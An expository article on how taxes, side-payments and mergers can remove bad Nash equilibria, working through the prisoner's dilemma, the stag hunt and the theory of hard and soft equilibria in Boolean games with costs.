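# Removing bad Nash equilibria: side-payments, merging players and mechanism design

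## Why players get stuck in outcomes they all dislike

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Examples include shops setting prices, countries deciding how much to pollute and drivers picking a route. The field's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. The mathematician John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise their choices. But in some games, every participant would prefer a different outcome to the equilibrium, and they remain stuck there because nobody gains by changing their choice alone.

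Economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to remove such equilibria by changing the game. Players can promise one another money for acting differently, or several players can merge into a single decision-maker. Someone outside the game, such as a government, can also tax some actions and subsidise others. In *Hard and Soft Equilibria in Boolean Games*, Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2014) compared payments with mergers in one model and found that each removes some equilibria that the other does not.

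### Two small games

To write a game down, one lists the players, the actions open to each player, and the payoffs. A profile is one choice of action for every player, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The payoff $u_i(a)$ is a number that measures how much player $i$ likes the profile $a$. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, a survey of markets in which software agents learn to trade, give the standard definition: a profile $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

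$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i,$$

where $a_{-i}^*$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The equilibrium is strict if the inequality is strict for every other action, so that anyone who moves alone loses something. The definition compares $a^*$ only with profiles that differ from it in one player's action. A profile that two players could reach by moving together plays no part in the test, however much better it is for both of them.

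The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example of players getting stuck in an outcome they both dislike. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, and the same is true for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is strict. Harrenstein and colleagues point out that it is also the only one of the four profiles that is not Pareto optimal, meaning the only one from which a player could gain without the other losing.

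A stag hunt has a different structure. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a deer if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) values a hare at 3 and a share of the deer at 4, while a hunter who waits for the deer alone gets nothing.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, the good profile is already an equilibrium. If the other hunter goes for the stag, a hunter gets 4 by joining in and 3 by hunting hare. But hunting hare together is an equilibrium too, since a hunter who switches to stag alone falls from 3 to 0. The hunters can get stuck hunting hare because neither trusts the other enough to hunt stag. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability $p$ expects $4p$ from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, and so should hunt stag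 only if $p$ is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets $p$ at 1/2, hunts hare.

Skyrms adds, following Hume, that the problem grows with the number of hunters if the hunt needs all of them. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the others turns up independently with probability $q$. With ten hunters, $q^9$ has to exceed 3/4, so $q$ must be above about 97 per cent. With a thousand hunters, $q$ must be above about 99.97 per cent.

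Trust would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who was certain the other would cooperate would still do better by defecting. A remedy there has to change the incentives. In the stag hunt, a remedy may only have to make it safe for one hunter to choose the stag, for instance by a promise of payment.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

The loss of 1 per player in the prisoner's dilemma above is a product of the numbers in the table. In general the loss has no upper limit, even with two players and two actions. Take any four payoffs $n_0 < n_1 < n_2 < n_3$ and arrange them like this:

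| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | $n_2, n_2$ | $n_0, n_3$ |
| **Low** | $n_3, n_0$ | $n_1, n_1$ |

With the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4 this is the prisoner's dilemma again. If $n_1 = n_0 + \varepsilon$ and $n_3 = n_2 + \varepsilon$ for some tiny $\varepsilon$, a player gets exactly $\varepsilon$ more by choosing Low than by choosing High, whatever the other player does. Both choosing Low is therefore still the only equilibrium, however large $n_2$ is. If $n_0$ is zero, $\varepsilon$ is one cent and $n_2$ is a million dollars, two players who each pursue the extra cent end up with one cent each, only a cent more than the worst payoff in the game, when they could have had a million dollars each.

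The loss here is about a hundred million times the temptation, and this ratio is the same whatever units the payoffs are measured in. The size of the loss is no guide to how hard the equilibrium is to remove. An equilibrium with a very large loss can rest on a very small incentive, in which case a small change in payoffs is enough to shift a player's choice.

### Externalities and the two classic remedies

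Economists attribute this problem to externalities, which are effects of one party's action on another party's payoff. Harrenstein and colleagues give the example of a factory that discharges effluent into a river upstream of a fish farm. The factory's owner bears none of the damage to the fish and so has no reason to consider it. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the apple trees in a neighbouring orchard. Because the beekeeper earns nothing from the apples, he or she may keep fewer hives than the two of them together would want. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's cooperation lowers that player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

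The two classic remedies are for the affected party to pay the other to behave differently, or for one owner to take over both activities and so bear all of the damage and receive all of the benefit. Economists trace the first to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). The second has roots in Coase's earlier work on why companies exist. *The Nature of the Firm* describes an entrepreneur who directs production inside a firm, replacing the prices and exchanges that direct it outside.

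Suppose that discharging the effluent saves the factory 2 and costs the fish farm 5. The farmer would pay up to 5 for clean water and the factory's owner would accept anything above 2, so a payment of 3 leaves both better off. A single owner of both businesses would stop the discharge without any payment, because it costs more than it saves. If the discharge saved the factory 6, neither remedy would stop it, because the farmer could not offer enough and a single owner would profit from continuing. Both remedies serve the parties' joint payoff, so they clean the river only when the discharge costs the farm more than it saves the factory.

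Either remedy can also be unavailable. Harrenstein and colleagues mention parties who cannot communicate and countries that lack the necessary laws. In the beekeeper's case, the orchard owner has a reason to pay only if the beekeeper can keep the bees away from the trees.

### What a group can do together

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players dislike the equilibrium, but the factory's owner is content with a dirty river. Without a payment, no alternative suits both parties. Whether "everyone would leave" an outcome can therefore depend on whether players can transfer payoff to each other.

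Transferable utility is the assumption that payoff can move between players one for one, so a player who gives up one unit gives another player exactly one unit. It holds if all players value a common currency equally. This is a strong assumption, since a hundred dollars means more to a poor player than to a rich one. But it simplifies the analysis of coalitions, which are sets of players able to make agreements with one another. The members of a coalition need to care only about their total payoff, because they can divide it as they please.

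Robert Aumann's concept of a strong Nash equilibrium, from 1959, extends the equilibrium test from single players to coalitions, without assuming transfers. A profile $a$ is a strong Nash equilibrium if there is no coalition $C$ with a joint change of actions $a'_C$ such that

$$u_i(a'_C, a_{-C}) > u_i(a) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } C,$$

while everyone outside $C$ stays put. Coalitions of one are included, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also an ordinary one. The coalition of all players is included too, so no strong Nash equilibrium is worse for everybody than some other profile.

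In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together is a strong Nash equilibrium, but hunting hare together is not, because both players would gain by switching to the stag together. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium. Both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation, and in each of the other three outcomes at least one player would gain by defecting alone. The players will therefore break an agreement to cooperate unless it is binding.

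If utility is transferable, the members of a coalition need only a higher total:

$$\sum_{i \in C} u_i(a'_C, a_{-C}) > \sum_{i \in C} u_i(a).$$

With side-payments, a group only needs its total payoff to rise for a joint change to be worthwhile. This condition is easier to meet than a gain for every member separately, so fewer outcomes are stable. The dirty river is a strong Nash equilibrium without side-payments, because the factory's owner would refuse any joint change. If the farmer can pay the owner, the two of them gain 3 in total by cleaning it up.

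### Removing the bad, securing the good, getting there

People trying to fix a bad equilibrium may have any of three goals: to stop the bad profile from being an equilibrium, to make a good profile an equilibrium, or to get the players to play the good profile. Achieving one does not guarantee the others.

Suppose an outsider pays the row player in the prisoner's dilemma 2 for cooperating. If the column player cooperates, the row player now gets 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation still isn't one either. The column player's incentives have not changed, so in the new equilibrium the row player cooperates and the column player defects.

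Repetition can do the reverse, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, in which after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Players can either always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each over the whole game, and a player who always defects against one expects 7, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection, the bad equilibrium, remains one too, because two constant defectors expect 5 each and a player who switched alone to conditional cooperation would expect 4.

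The stag hunt already has a good equilibrium, but players may not reach it. Skyrms studied models of cultural evolution, all with the same payoff table, in which more successful behaviour spreads through a population. When almost everyone hunts hare, hunting hare has the highest payoff, so the population returns to everyone hunting hare. Small random shocks can shift the population to hunting stag, but they can also shift it back, and when the shocks are rare it spends almost all its time hunting hare. Stag hunting has better prospects if individuals can learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters then find one another and prosper, and if strategies change slowly enough, the hare hunters come to imitate them.

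Players may not reach an equilibrium even when a game has only one and it is excellent. Bichler and colleagues review results in which learning agents cycle or behave chaotically. Reaching an equilibrium can also take too long. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* describes a restaurant game whose players would need on the order of $2^{100}$ rounds to learn everything about one another's preferences.

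Harrenstein and colleagues focus mainly on removing the bad profile. They define eliminating an equilibrium as changing the game so that the profile is no longer a Nash equilibrium, and they describe such outcomes as "no longer stable". From here on, "unstable" means that some player, or some merged group acting as one player, can now gain by changing strategy.

Researchers who study learning use "stable" in a different sense. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) defines a point as stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close, and unstable otherwise. An equilibrium can be unstable in this sense. The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 3, so neither hunter gains by changing. But learning players would not stay there. If both probabilities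 drift slightly above 3/4, the stag becomes the better choice for each hunter and both probabilities keep rising. If they drift below, both hunters move towards hunting hare.

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is the opposite case. It is a strict equilibrium, and under many common learning rules, play that comes near a strict equilibrium converges to it. For mixed equilibria, where players randomise, So and Ma prove a more favourable result: if one is robustly stable under a broad family of self-interested learning rules, then no nearby profile is better for everyone. But the theorem ignores any part of a player's payoff that the player's own action cannot affect, which is an important limitation when there are externalities. If a neighbour's smoke harms me equally whatever I do, the harm has no influence on what I learn, so the theorem doesn't count it. Learners can therefore settle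 into a mixed equilibrium that is bad for all of them, just as they can settle into a strict one like mutual defection.

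## Testing whether changed costs can remove an equilibrium

Taxes, subsidies and side-payments change what an action costs the player who takes it. Some equilibria survive every change of this kind, so a designer should check for them before working out a payment. Harrenstein and colleagues give a test for whether changed costs can remove an equilibrium of a Boolean game, in which players will not give up their goals to save money. The result depends only on the goals, so a designer can run the test without knowing the current costs.

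### Boolean games with costs

A Boolean game has a set of variables, $p, q, r, \dots$, each either true or false. Each variable belongs to one player, who alone decides its value. A player with $k$ variables has $2^k$ possible actions, and a profile fixes the value of every variable. A player with no variables, called a dummy player, has a goal but no choices to make.

A goal is a logical formula such as "$q$ or $r$". It can involve other players' variables, so one player's choice can decide whether another player reaches their goal, which is how externalities arise in Boolean games. Each player $i$ also bears a cost $c_i(v) \ge 0$ at each profile $v$. A global cost function can set this cost separately for every player and every profile. A local cost function assigns a cost to each value of each variable, and the player who controls the variable bears it, so players' costs depend only on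 their own choices.

If $\mu_i$ is the highest cost that player $i$ bears at any profile, then $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i(v) = \begin{cases} 1 + \mu_i - c_i(v) & \text{if } v \text{ satisfies } i\text{'s goal,} \\ -c_i(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A player who reaches the goal gets at least 1, and a player who misses it gets at most 0. Players therefore always prefer reaching their goal, and they compare costs only between profiles that both satisfy the goal or both miss it. Raising costs cannot change this preference, because the bonus for reaching the goal rises with the player's highest cost, $\mu_i$. If a tax raises that cost from 11 to 1,000,000, the bonus rises from 12 to 1,000,001. Paolo Turrini's *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) also includes taxes in the bonus. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so the size of the difference between two payoffs has no meaning.

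In *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) defend ranking goals above costs by arguing that no tax would persuade someone whose goal is to stay alive to act against it. Harrenstein and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that should save energy, but never in a way that interferes with its task. Costs still matter in the model because, without them, a player who could not reach the goal would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

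### An equilibrium that leaves two players without their goals

In Harrenstein and colleagues' first example, player 1 controls $p$, player 2 controls $q$ and $r$, and player 3 is a dummy. Players 1 and 3 want $q$ to be true. Player 2 wants $q$ or $r$ to be true. Setting $q$ to true costs player 2 ten, and every other setting of a variable costs its owner one. Player 2 has four options:

| Player 2's choice | Cost to player 2 | Player 2's goal | Goals of players 1 and 3 | Player 2's payoff |
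|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ true, $r$ true | 11 | reached | reached | 1 |
| $q$ true, $r$ false | 11 | reached | reached | 1 |
| $q$ false, $r$ true | 2 | reached | missed | 10 |
| $q$ false, $r$ false | 2 | missed | missed | −2 |

Player 2 sets $q$ to false and $r$ to true. Player 1's cost is 1 whether $p$ is true or false, and $p$ does not affect anyone's goal, so the game has two equilibria that differ only in $p$. Players 1 and 3 miss their goals in both, although all three players would reach their goals if $q$ were true.

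A designer can solve this problem by charging player 2 more than 9 extra for setting $q$ to false, which makes setting $q$ to true the cheaper way to reach player 2's goal. Player 2 then bears a cost of 11 instead of 2 but still reaches the goal. No charge could induce player 2 to set both variables to false, because doing so would give up the goal.

### Hard and soft equilibria

Harrenstein and colleagues separate the effect of goals from the effect of costs by starting with the same game with all costs set to zero. Its equilibria are the initial equilibria, $\text{INIT}(G)$. In this zero-cost game, a player gains only by reaching a goal they were missing, and that is a gain under any other costs too. Adding costs can therefore remove initial equilibria, but it cannot turn any other profile into an equilibrium.

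A hard equilibrium is a profile that is an equilibrium under every cost function. A soft equilibrium is an initial equilibrium that is not hard, so it is an equilibrium under some costs and not under others. With $\text{NE}(G)$ for the equilibria of the game at its actual costs, the sets relate as follows:

$$\text{HARD}(G) \subseteq \text{NE}(G) \subseteq \text{INIT}(G), \qquad \text{SOFT}(G) = \text{INIT}(G) \setminus \text{HARD}(G).$$

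A soft equilibrium need not be an equilibrium at the actual costs. It is called present if it is one and absent if it is not. A designer can try to remove a present soft equilibrium or bring in an absent one. The example above has six initial equilibria, one for each profile in which $q$ or $r$ is true, none of which is hard. The two in which $q$ is false are present, and the four in which $q$ is true, where everyone reaches their goal, are absent.

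Checking every possible cost function would take forever, but two results make it unnecessary. By Harrenstein and colleagues' Proposition 5, a profile is a hard equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- every player who controls a variable reaches their goal, and
- any change of action by any one player would make that player miss the goal.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a player with at least one variable misses their goal. If we make another of that player's actions free and charge for all the rest, the player gains by switching to the free action, so the profile was not hard. The same argument applies if the player reaches the goal but has another action that also reaches it, and we make that action free. The conditions are also sufficient, because when both hold, any player who changes their action goes from reaching their goal to missing it, and no saving can make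 up for that.

By Proposition 6, an initial equilibrium is soft exactly when some player has another action that leaves their goal as it was, reached under both actions or missed under both. If a player has such an action, making it their cheapest gives them a reason to switch. If no player does, anyone who switches either loses a goal, which is never a gain, or newly reaches one, which would have been a gain at zero cost too. The second case can't occur in an initial equilibrium, so no costs could make anyone switch.

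The proofs use only local cost functions, which price each setting of a variable and don't make one player's charge depend on what the others do. So if any change in costs can remove a profile, a designer can remove it with local costs alone.

### A checklist for a single profile

Together the two results give a procedure for any profile:

1. Look for a player who misses their goal and could reach it by changing only their own variables. If there is one, the profile is not an equilibrium under any costs.
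2. Otherwise, look for a player with another action that leaves their own goal as it was. If there is one, the profile is soft, and a change in that player's costs can remove it.
3. If there is no such player, the profile is hard.
4. If the profile is soft, compare costs. If one of the alternatives found in step 2 is cheaper for the player concerned, the equilibrium is absent. If none is, it is present, and the extra cost of an alternative shows how large an incentive the player needs.

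In *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games* (2017), Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge call the move in step 1 a hard deviation and the move in step 2 a soft deviation.

In another example from Harrenstein and colleagues, three players control $p$, $q$ and $r$ respectively. Player 1 wants $q$ to be true if $r$ is true, and $p$ to be true if $r$ is false. Player 2 wants $q$ and $r$ both to be false if $p$ is true. Player 3 wants $q$ to be true if $r$ is true. In the table, a bar marks a variable that is false.

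| Profile | Players who reach their goal | Costs to players 1, 2, 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $pqr$ | 1, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | Soft, present |
| $pq\bar r$ | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 6 | Never an equilibrium: player 2 changes $q$ |
| $p\bar q r$ | none | 1, 4, 2 | Never an equilibrium: player 3 changes $r$ |
| $p\bar q\bar r$ | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | Hard |
| $\bar p qr$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 1 | Soft, absent |
| $\bar p q\bar r$ | 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | Never an equilibrium: player 1 changes $p$ |
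| $\bar p\bar q r$ | 2 | 3, 2, 3 | Never an equilibrium: player 3 changes $r$ |
| $\bar p\bar q\bar r$ | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 1 | Never an equilibrium: player 1 changes $p$ |

A designer would want to remove the profile $pqr$ because player 2 misses their goal there. No player could newly reach their goal by moving alone, so the profile passes step 1. In step 2, each player has an alternative that doesn't change whether they reach their own goal. The alternative costs players 1 and 2 one more each than $pqr$ does, and player 3 three more. An incentive slightly above 1 for player 1 or player 2 is therefore enough to remove the equilibrium.

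The outcome depends on which of them receives it. If player 1 switches, play moves to $\bar p qr$, where everyone reaches their goal and nobody else wants to move. If player 2 switches, play moves to $p\bar q r$, where nobody reaches their goal. Player 3 would then want to change $r$, which leads to the hard equilibrium $p\bar q\bar r$, but the designer would be relying on player 3 to make that change.

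The checklist is quick here because each player has only one alternative at each profile, but a player who controls 20 Boolean variables has 1,048,575 alternatives. Wooldridge and colleagues prove that checking whether a profile is an equilibrium is co-NP-complete, even with a single player and no costs. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

### Are hard equilibria rare and good?

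Harrenstein and colleagues argue that hard equilibria, which no tax or payment can remove, are little cause for concern because they are rare and every player reaches their goal in them.

They use "rare" to mean that the conditions are demanding. They do not count how often hard equilibria occur, and that frequency depends on which goals one considers typical. Suppose each player controls one variable, and a coin toss decides, for each player and profile, whether the profile satisfies the player's goal. Each player can then move to only one other profile, so there are four equally likely cases for whether the player's goal is met before and after moving. An initial equilibrium excludes the case where a player misses their goal but could reach it by moving. Of the three cases left, a hard equilibrium allows only the one where the player meets their goal and would lose it by moving. With three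 players, an initial equilibrium therefore has a 1 in 27 chance of being hard, and the chance is lower still if players control more variables.

But real goals are not random, and games in which players need to coordinate routinely have hard equilibria. Wooldridge and colleagues describe two players who each control one variable and want the two to match. Both variables being true is a hard equilibrium, and so is both being false. A designer who wants both to be true cannot rule out the equilibrium in which both are false with any tax.

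The same game shows how a hard equilibrium can be bad. Suppose that setting a variable to true costs its owner 1 and setting it to false costs 1,000. If both variables are false, both players reach their goals, but each incurs a cost of 1,000 when they could have reached them at a cost of 1. Both would prefer to switch, but no change in costs gives either of them a reason to move alone. The argument that hard equilibria are good relies on what Wooldridge and colleagues call qualitative social welfare, which is the number of players who reach their goals, regardless of cost. In the three-player game above, the hard equilibrium costs the players 6 in total, while the absent soft equilibrium $\bar p qr$ satisfies the same goals for 5.

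Dummy players are a more serious exception. Suppose a factory's goal is to discharge effluent, and a fish farmer downstream wants the river clean but controls no variables. Discharging is a hard equilibrium because the factory's owner reaches the goal by discharging and would lose it by stopping. The farmer can never reach the goal. Harrenstein and colleagues exempt dummies from the first condition of Proposition 5, so the claim that everyone reaches their goal holds only in games without them. Merging players could remove both this equilibrium and the expensive one in the matching game. A merged factory and fish farm would have two incompatible goals, so it would take whichever action cost less. In the matching game, a merged player could change both variables together.

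### If goals have a price

An equilibrium is hard only because goals outrank costs. Suppose instead that reaching the goal is worth a fixed amount, say 10, to each player. In the three-player game, player 1 would save 1 by leaving the hard equilibrium $p\bar q\bar r$ but lose the 10 from reaching the goal. An extra charge of more than 9 for staying would therefore remove the equilibrium. If reaching the goal were worth only 0.5, the profile would not be an equilibrium even without a charge.

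With ordinary numerical payoffs, a large enough charge can remove any equilibrium in which at least one player has another action, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. No equilibrium is then strictly hard, and taxes can create equilibria that did not exist at zero cost. If a player can switch actions without changing whether their goal is achieved, a charge on their current action just above the cost difference still makes them switch, whatever the goal is worth.

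Hard and soft equilibria thus differ only in the size of the incentive needed to remove them. If reaching a goal is worth 10, removing the soft equilibrium $pqr$ takes an incentive just above 1, and removing the hard one takes an incentive just above 9. A designer who can spend or charge at most 5 can therefore remove only the soft one, as in the original model. The checklist is most useful where goals are worth far more than any incentive on offer, or where agents are programmed to put their goals first.

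Later work on Boolean games has kept the strict ranking. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) applies it to games with infinitely many rounds, where a goal can concern the whole course of play. In one example, two robots' first priority is never to crash into each other, and their second is to keep their average costs low. Taxes can change the robots' routes but cannot make a crash worthwhile. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) uses the same ranking in a model of moral hazard, the problem of motivating people whose actions one cannot fully observe.

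### Removing several equilibria at once

Two equilibria can each be soft even if no costs remove both. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example with two soft equilibria, $A$ and $B$, and a third profile, $M$. Player 1 can move between $A$ and $M$, and player 2 between $B$ and $M$, without affecting their own goals. A player who makes any other move from these three profiles loses a goal.

To remove $A$, the designer has to make player 1 prefer $M$ to $A$, and to remove $B$, the designer has to make player 2 prefer $M$ to $B$. If the designer does both, $M$ becomes an equilibrium because neither player 1 nor player 2 wants to leave it. In the example, $M$ is worse for all three players than $A$ or $B$ was.

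The three profiles form a trap, a set that no player can leave without giving up a goal they have reached. A hard equilibrium is a trap with one profile in it. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that a designer can remove a whole set of profiles at once exactly when every smallest trap inside it contains a loop. A loop is a series of moves by at least two players that returns to its starting point without any mover losing their goal. If there is a loop, the designer can set costs so that someone always wants to make the next move. The result requires global cost functions, and the question was still open for local ones in the 2017 paper.

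### From equilibria to properties

Designers often care more about a property of the outcome, such as whether the river is clean, than about one exact profile, so the single-profile test can mislead them. Suppose the fish farmer now controls one variable, whether to feed the fish in the morning or the evening. The farmer misses the goal at either time, so by Proposition 6 the equilibrium with the discharge becomes soft. But changing costs can alter only the feeding time, and the factory keeps discharging.

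*Hard and Soft Preparation Sets in Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2016) extends the theory to sets of profiles. It uses preparation sets, or prep sets, which Mark Voorneveld introduced in 2004. A prep set is a non-empty set of profiles such that, from any profile in the set, each player has at least one best response that stays inside it. A single profile is a prep set exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. A logical formula describes the set of profiles that make it true, so one can ask whether any given formula describes a prep set.

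A hard prep set is one that remains a prep set under every cost function, and a soft one is a prep set under some costs and not under others. The test for hardness again uses only the goals. From each profile in the set, and for each player,

- every action that reaches the player's goal must stay in the set, and
- if no action reaches the goal, all of the player's actions must stay in the set.

The second condition is needed because a player who cannot reach the goal will take the action with the lowest cost, and a designer can choose which action that is.

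The property "the factory discharges" passes this test. The factory's owner reaches the goal only by discharging. The farmer cannot reach the goal and cannot stop the discharge by changing the feeding time. The property is therefore hard, even though each profile that has it is soft.

A hard prep set can also include profiles that are never equilibria. The journal article changes player 2's goal in the three-player game so that $\bar p q\bar r$ no longer satisfies it. The property "$q$ and $r$ are both false" is then hard. It holds at $\bar p\bar q\bar r$, which player 1 always wants to leave, but player 1 can change only $p$ and so cannot affect whether the property holds.

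Hardness is less informative about what players will do when it applies to a prep set than when it applies to a single equilibrium. The set of all profiles is a hard prep set in every game, so hardness is less informative for larger sets. A player with several best responses may also leave a hard prep set, because the set needs to contain only one of them.

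## Designing a payment that makes one player move

A tax can remove any soft equilibrium, whether or not anyone gains from the change. Side-payments can remove only some, because another player has to offer the payment and will do so only if the move is worth the money. Suppose the fish farmer from the last example feeds the fish in the morning because it is cheaper than in the evening. A tax on morning feeding would change the farmer's choice, but the factory gains nothing from a later feeding, so it wouldn't pay for one.

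### Transfers and blocking

Harrenstein and colleagues describe side-payments with a transfer function $\tau$, which the players fix before the game starts. For any two players $i$ and $j$ and any profile $v$, the number $\tau(i,j,v) \ge 0$ is what $i$ pays $j$ if $v$ is the outcome. On balance, player $i$ receives

$$\tau_i(v) = \sum_{j} \tau(j,i,v) - \sum_{j} \tau(i,j,v),$$

and $i$'s cost at $v$ changes from $c_i(v)$ to $c_i(v) - \tau_i(v)$. Whatever one player receives, another player pays, so these balances add up to zero. There is one restriction, $\tau_i(v) \le c_i(v)$. Payments can reimburse a player's whole cost but cannot leave the player with a profit.

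A coalition $C$ blocks a profile $v$ if its members can arrange payments among themselves that make one of them, $i$, want to move. Let $v'$ be the profile after $i$'s move, and let $u^\tau$ be the payoffs once the promises are in place. The two conditions are

$$u_i^\tau(v') > u_i^\tau(v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_j^\tau(v') > u_j(v) \ \text{ for every member } j \text{ of } C.$$

The first condition gives player $i$ a reason to move. The second ensures that all members, including those who pay, end up better off than they were at $v$ before any promises.

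The second condition needs care because a player's bonus for reaching a goal depends on the player's highest cost. If the condition is taken literally, a player could appear better off at $v'$ just by promising a huge payment at some irrelevant profile, since this would raise their highest cost and therefore their bonus. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing costs directly in their proofs.

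Their example is the three-player game from the previous section, in which players 1, 2 and 3 control $p$, $q$ and $r$. At the equilibrium $pqr$, only player 2 misses their goal. Player 2 would reach it if player 1 set $p$ to false, but that would raise player 1's cost from 2 to 3. So player 2 promises to pay player 1 an amount $x$ if the outcome is $\bar p qr$. Any $x$ above 1 makes player 1 want to move. If $x$ is 1.5, player 1's cost falls from 2 to 1.5. Player 2 reaches the goal, and their cost, including the payment, falls from 3 to 2.5. Player 2 would be willing to pay far more to reach the goal, but the restriction on transfers caps $x$ at 3, which is player 1's cost at $\bar p qr$.

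A coalition can also block a profile just to save money. If player 3 set $r$ to false at $pqr$, player 3's cost would rise from 3 to 6, while players 1 and 2 would each save 2. Neither of them would cover the increase alone. If they pay player 3 1.75 each, player 3's cost after the payments is 2.5, and all three players have lower costs than before.

### Which equilibria the players can buy their way out of

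Harrenstein and colleagues' Proposition 10 makes it unnecessary to search through transfer functions. It concerns soft equilibria that are present at the actual costs. Side-payments can eliminate such an equilibrium $v$ exactly when there is a coalition $C$, a member $i$ whose cost at $v$ is above zero, and a move by $i$ to some $v'$ that makes no member lose a goal they had reached, and

- some member who misses their goal at $v$ reaches it at $v'$, or
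- the members' total cost is lower at $v'$ than at $v$.

A member who would lose their goal because of the move would never agree to it, since no payment can compensate for that loss. If the move does not change whether any member reaches their goal, every member's cost has to fall. Payments within the coalition cancel out, so this is possible only if the coalition's total cost falls. The mover's cost at $v$ must be above zero, because it has to fall and the restriction on transfers does not allow a cost below zero.

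In the other direction, the proof constructs the payment. If some member newly reaches a goal, that member pays the mover's extra cost plus a little more. If the gain is only a saving, the members who save money share the mover's extra cost in proportion to their savings. In both cases, the money goes to one player and is due at one profile. Corollary 11 states the general result that if side-payments can eliminate a present equilibrium, payments to one player at one profile are enough. Several players may still have to contribute, as in the example with player 3.

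Two players are always enough when costs are local, meaning that each player's cost depends only on their own action. Nobody else saves money when player $i$ moves, so only a player who newly reaches their goal has a reason to pay, and that player will cover the whole amount. Proposition 12 therefore requires a player $i$ with a move that doesn't change whether $i$ reaches their own goal, and another player $j$ who misses their goal before the move and reaches it afterwards. The printed statement omits a necessary condition, that $i$'s current cost is above zero. If $i$'s current action is free, no reimbursement can make another action cheaper.

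The first example in the previous section, where player 2 saved money by setting $q$ to false, had local costs. Player 1 can solve the problem by promising player 2 more than 9 for setting $q$ to true. Player 3 can make the same promise, even though player 3 controls no variables.

### A payment that the payer can avoid

Blocking compares only two profiles, $v$ and $v'$, so a player may still want to leave $v'$. In the three-player game, player 2 does. The table shows the four profiles in which $r$ is true, with a payment of 1.5. Each pair of numbers gives the costs to players 1 and 2.

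| Profile | Players who reach their goal | No payment | Payment due only at $\bar p qr$ | Payment due whenever $p$ is false and $r$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $pqr$ | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| $\bar p qr$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| $\bar p\bar q r$ | 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| $p\bar q r$ | none | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

Suppose the payment is due only at $\bar p qr$ and player 1 sets $p$ to false. Player 2 then reaches the goal whatever the value of $q$, so setting $q$ to false avoids the payment and lowers player 2's cost from 2.5 to 2. Changing the payment $x$ would not help, because player 1 moves only if $x$ is above 1, and player 2's cost of $1 + x$ at $\bar p qr$ is then above 2.

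Player 1 is now worse off than at the start, with a missed goal and a cost of 3 that nobody reimburses. Player 1 would set $p$ back to true, which lowers the cost to 1. Player 2, who misses the goal again, would set $q$ back to true to save 1. Play would return to $pqr$, where player 1 has the same incentive to move because of the promise. If player 3 sets $r$ to false while $p$ is true and $q$ is false, play stops at the hard equilibrium $p\bar q\bar r$. This is the only equilibrium left in the game, so the promise has removed $pqr$ without making $\bar p qr$ an equilibrium.

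The solution is to make the payment depend only on actions that the payer does not control. *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players* (Goranko, 2012) studies promises that depend on the recipient's action alone. Such a promise lowers the payer's payoff by the same amount whatever the payer does, so it cannot change how the payer ranks their own actions. If player 2 owes $x$ whenever $p$ is false, setting $q$ to false no longer avoids the payment and raises player 2's cost from $1 + x$ to $2 + x$. Player 3 has no reason to change $r$ either, since that would raise their cost from 1 to 3. The profile $\bar p qr$ is then an equilibrium in which everyone reaches their goal.

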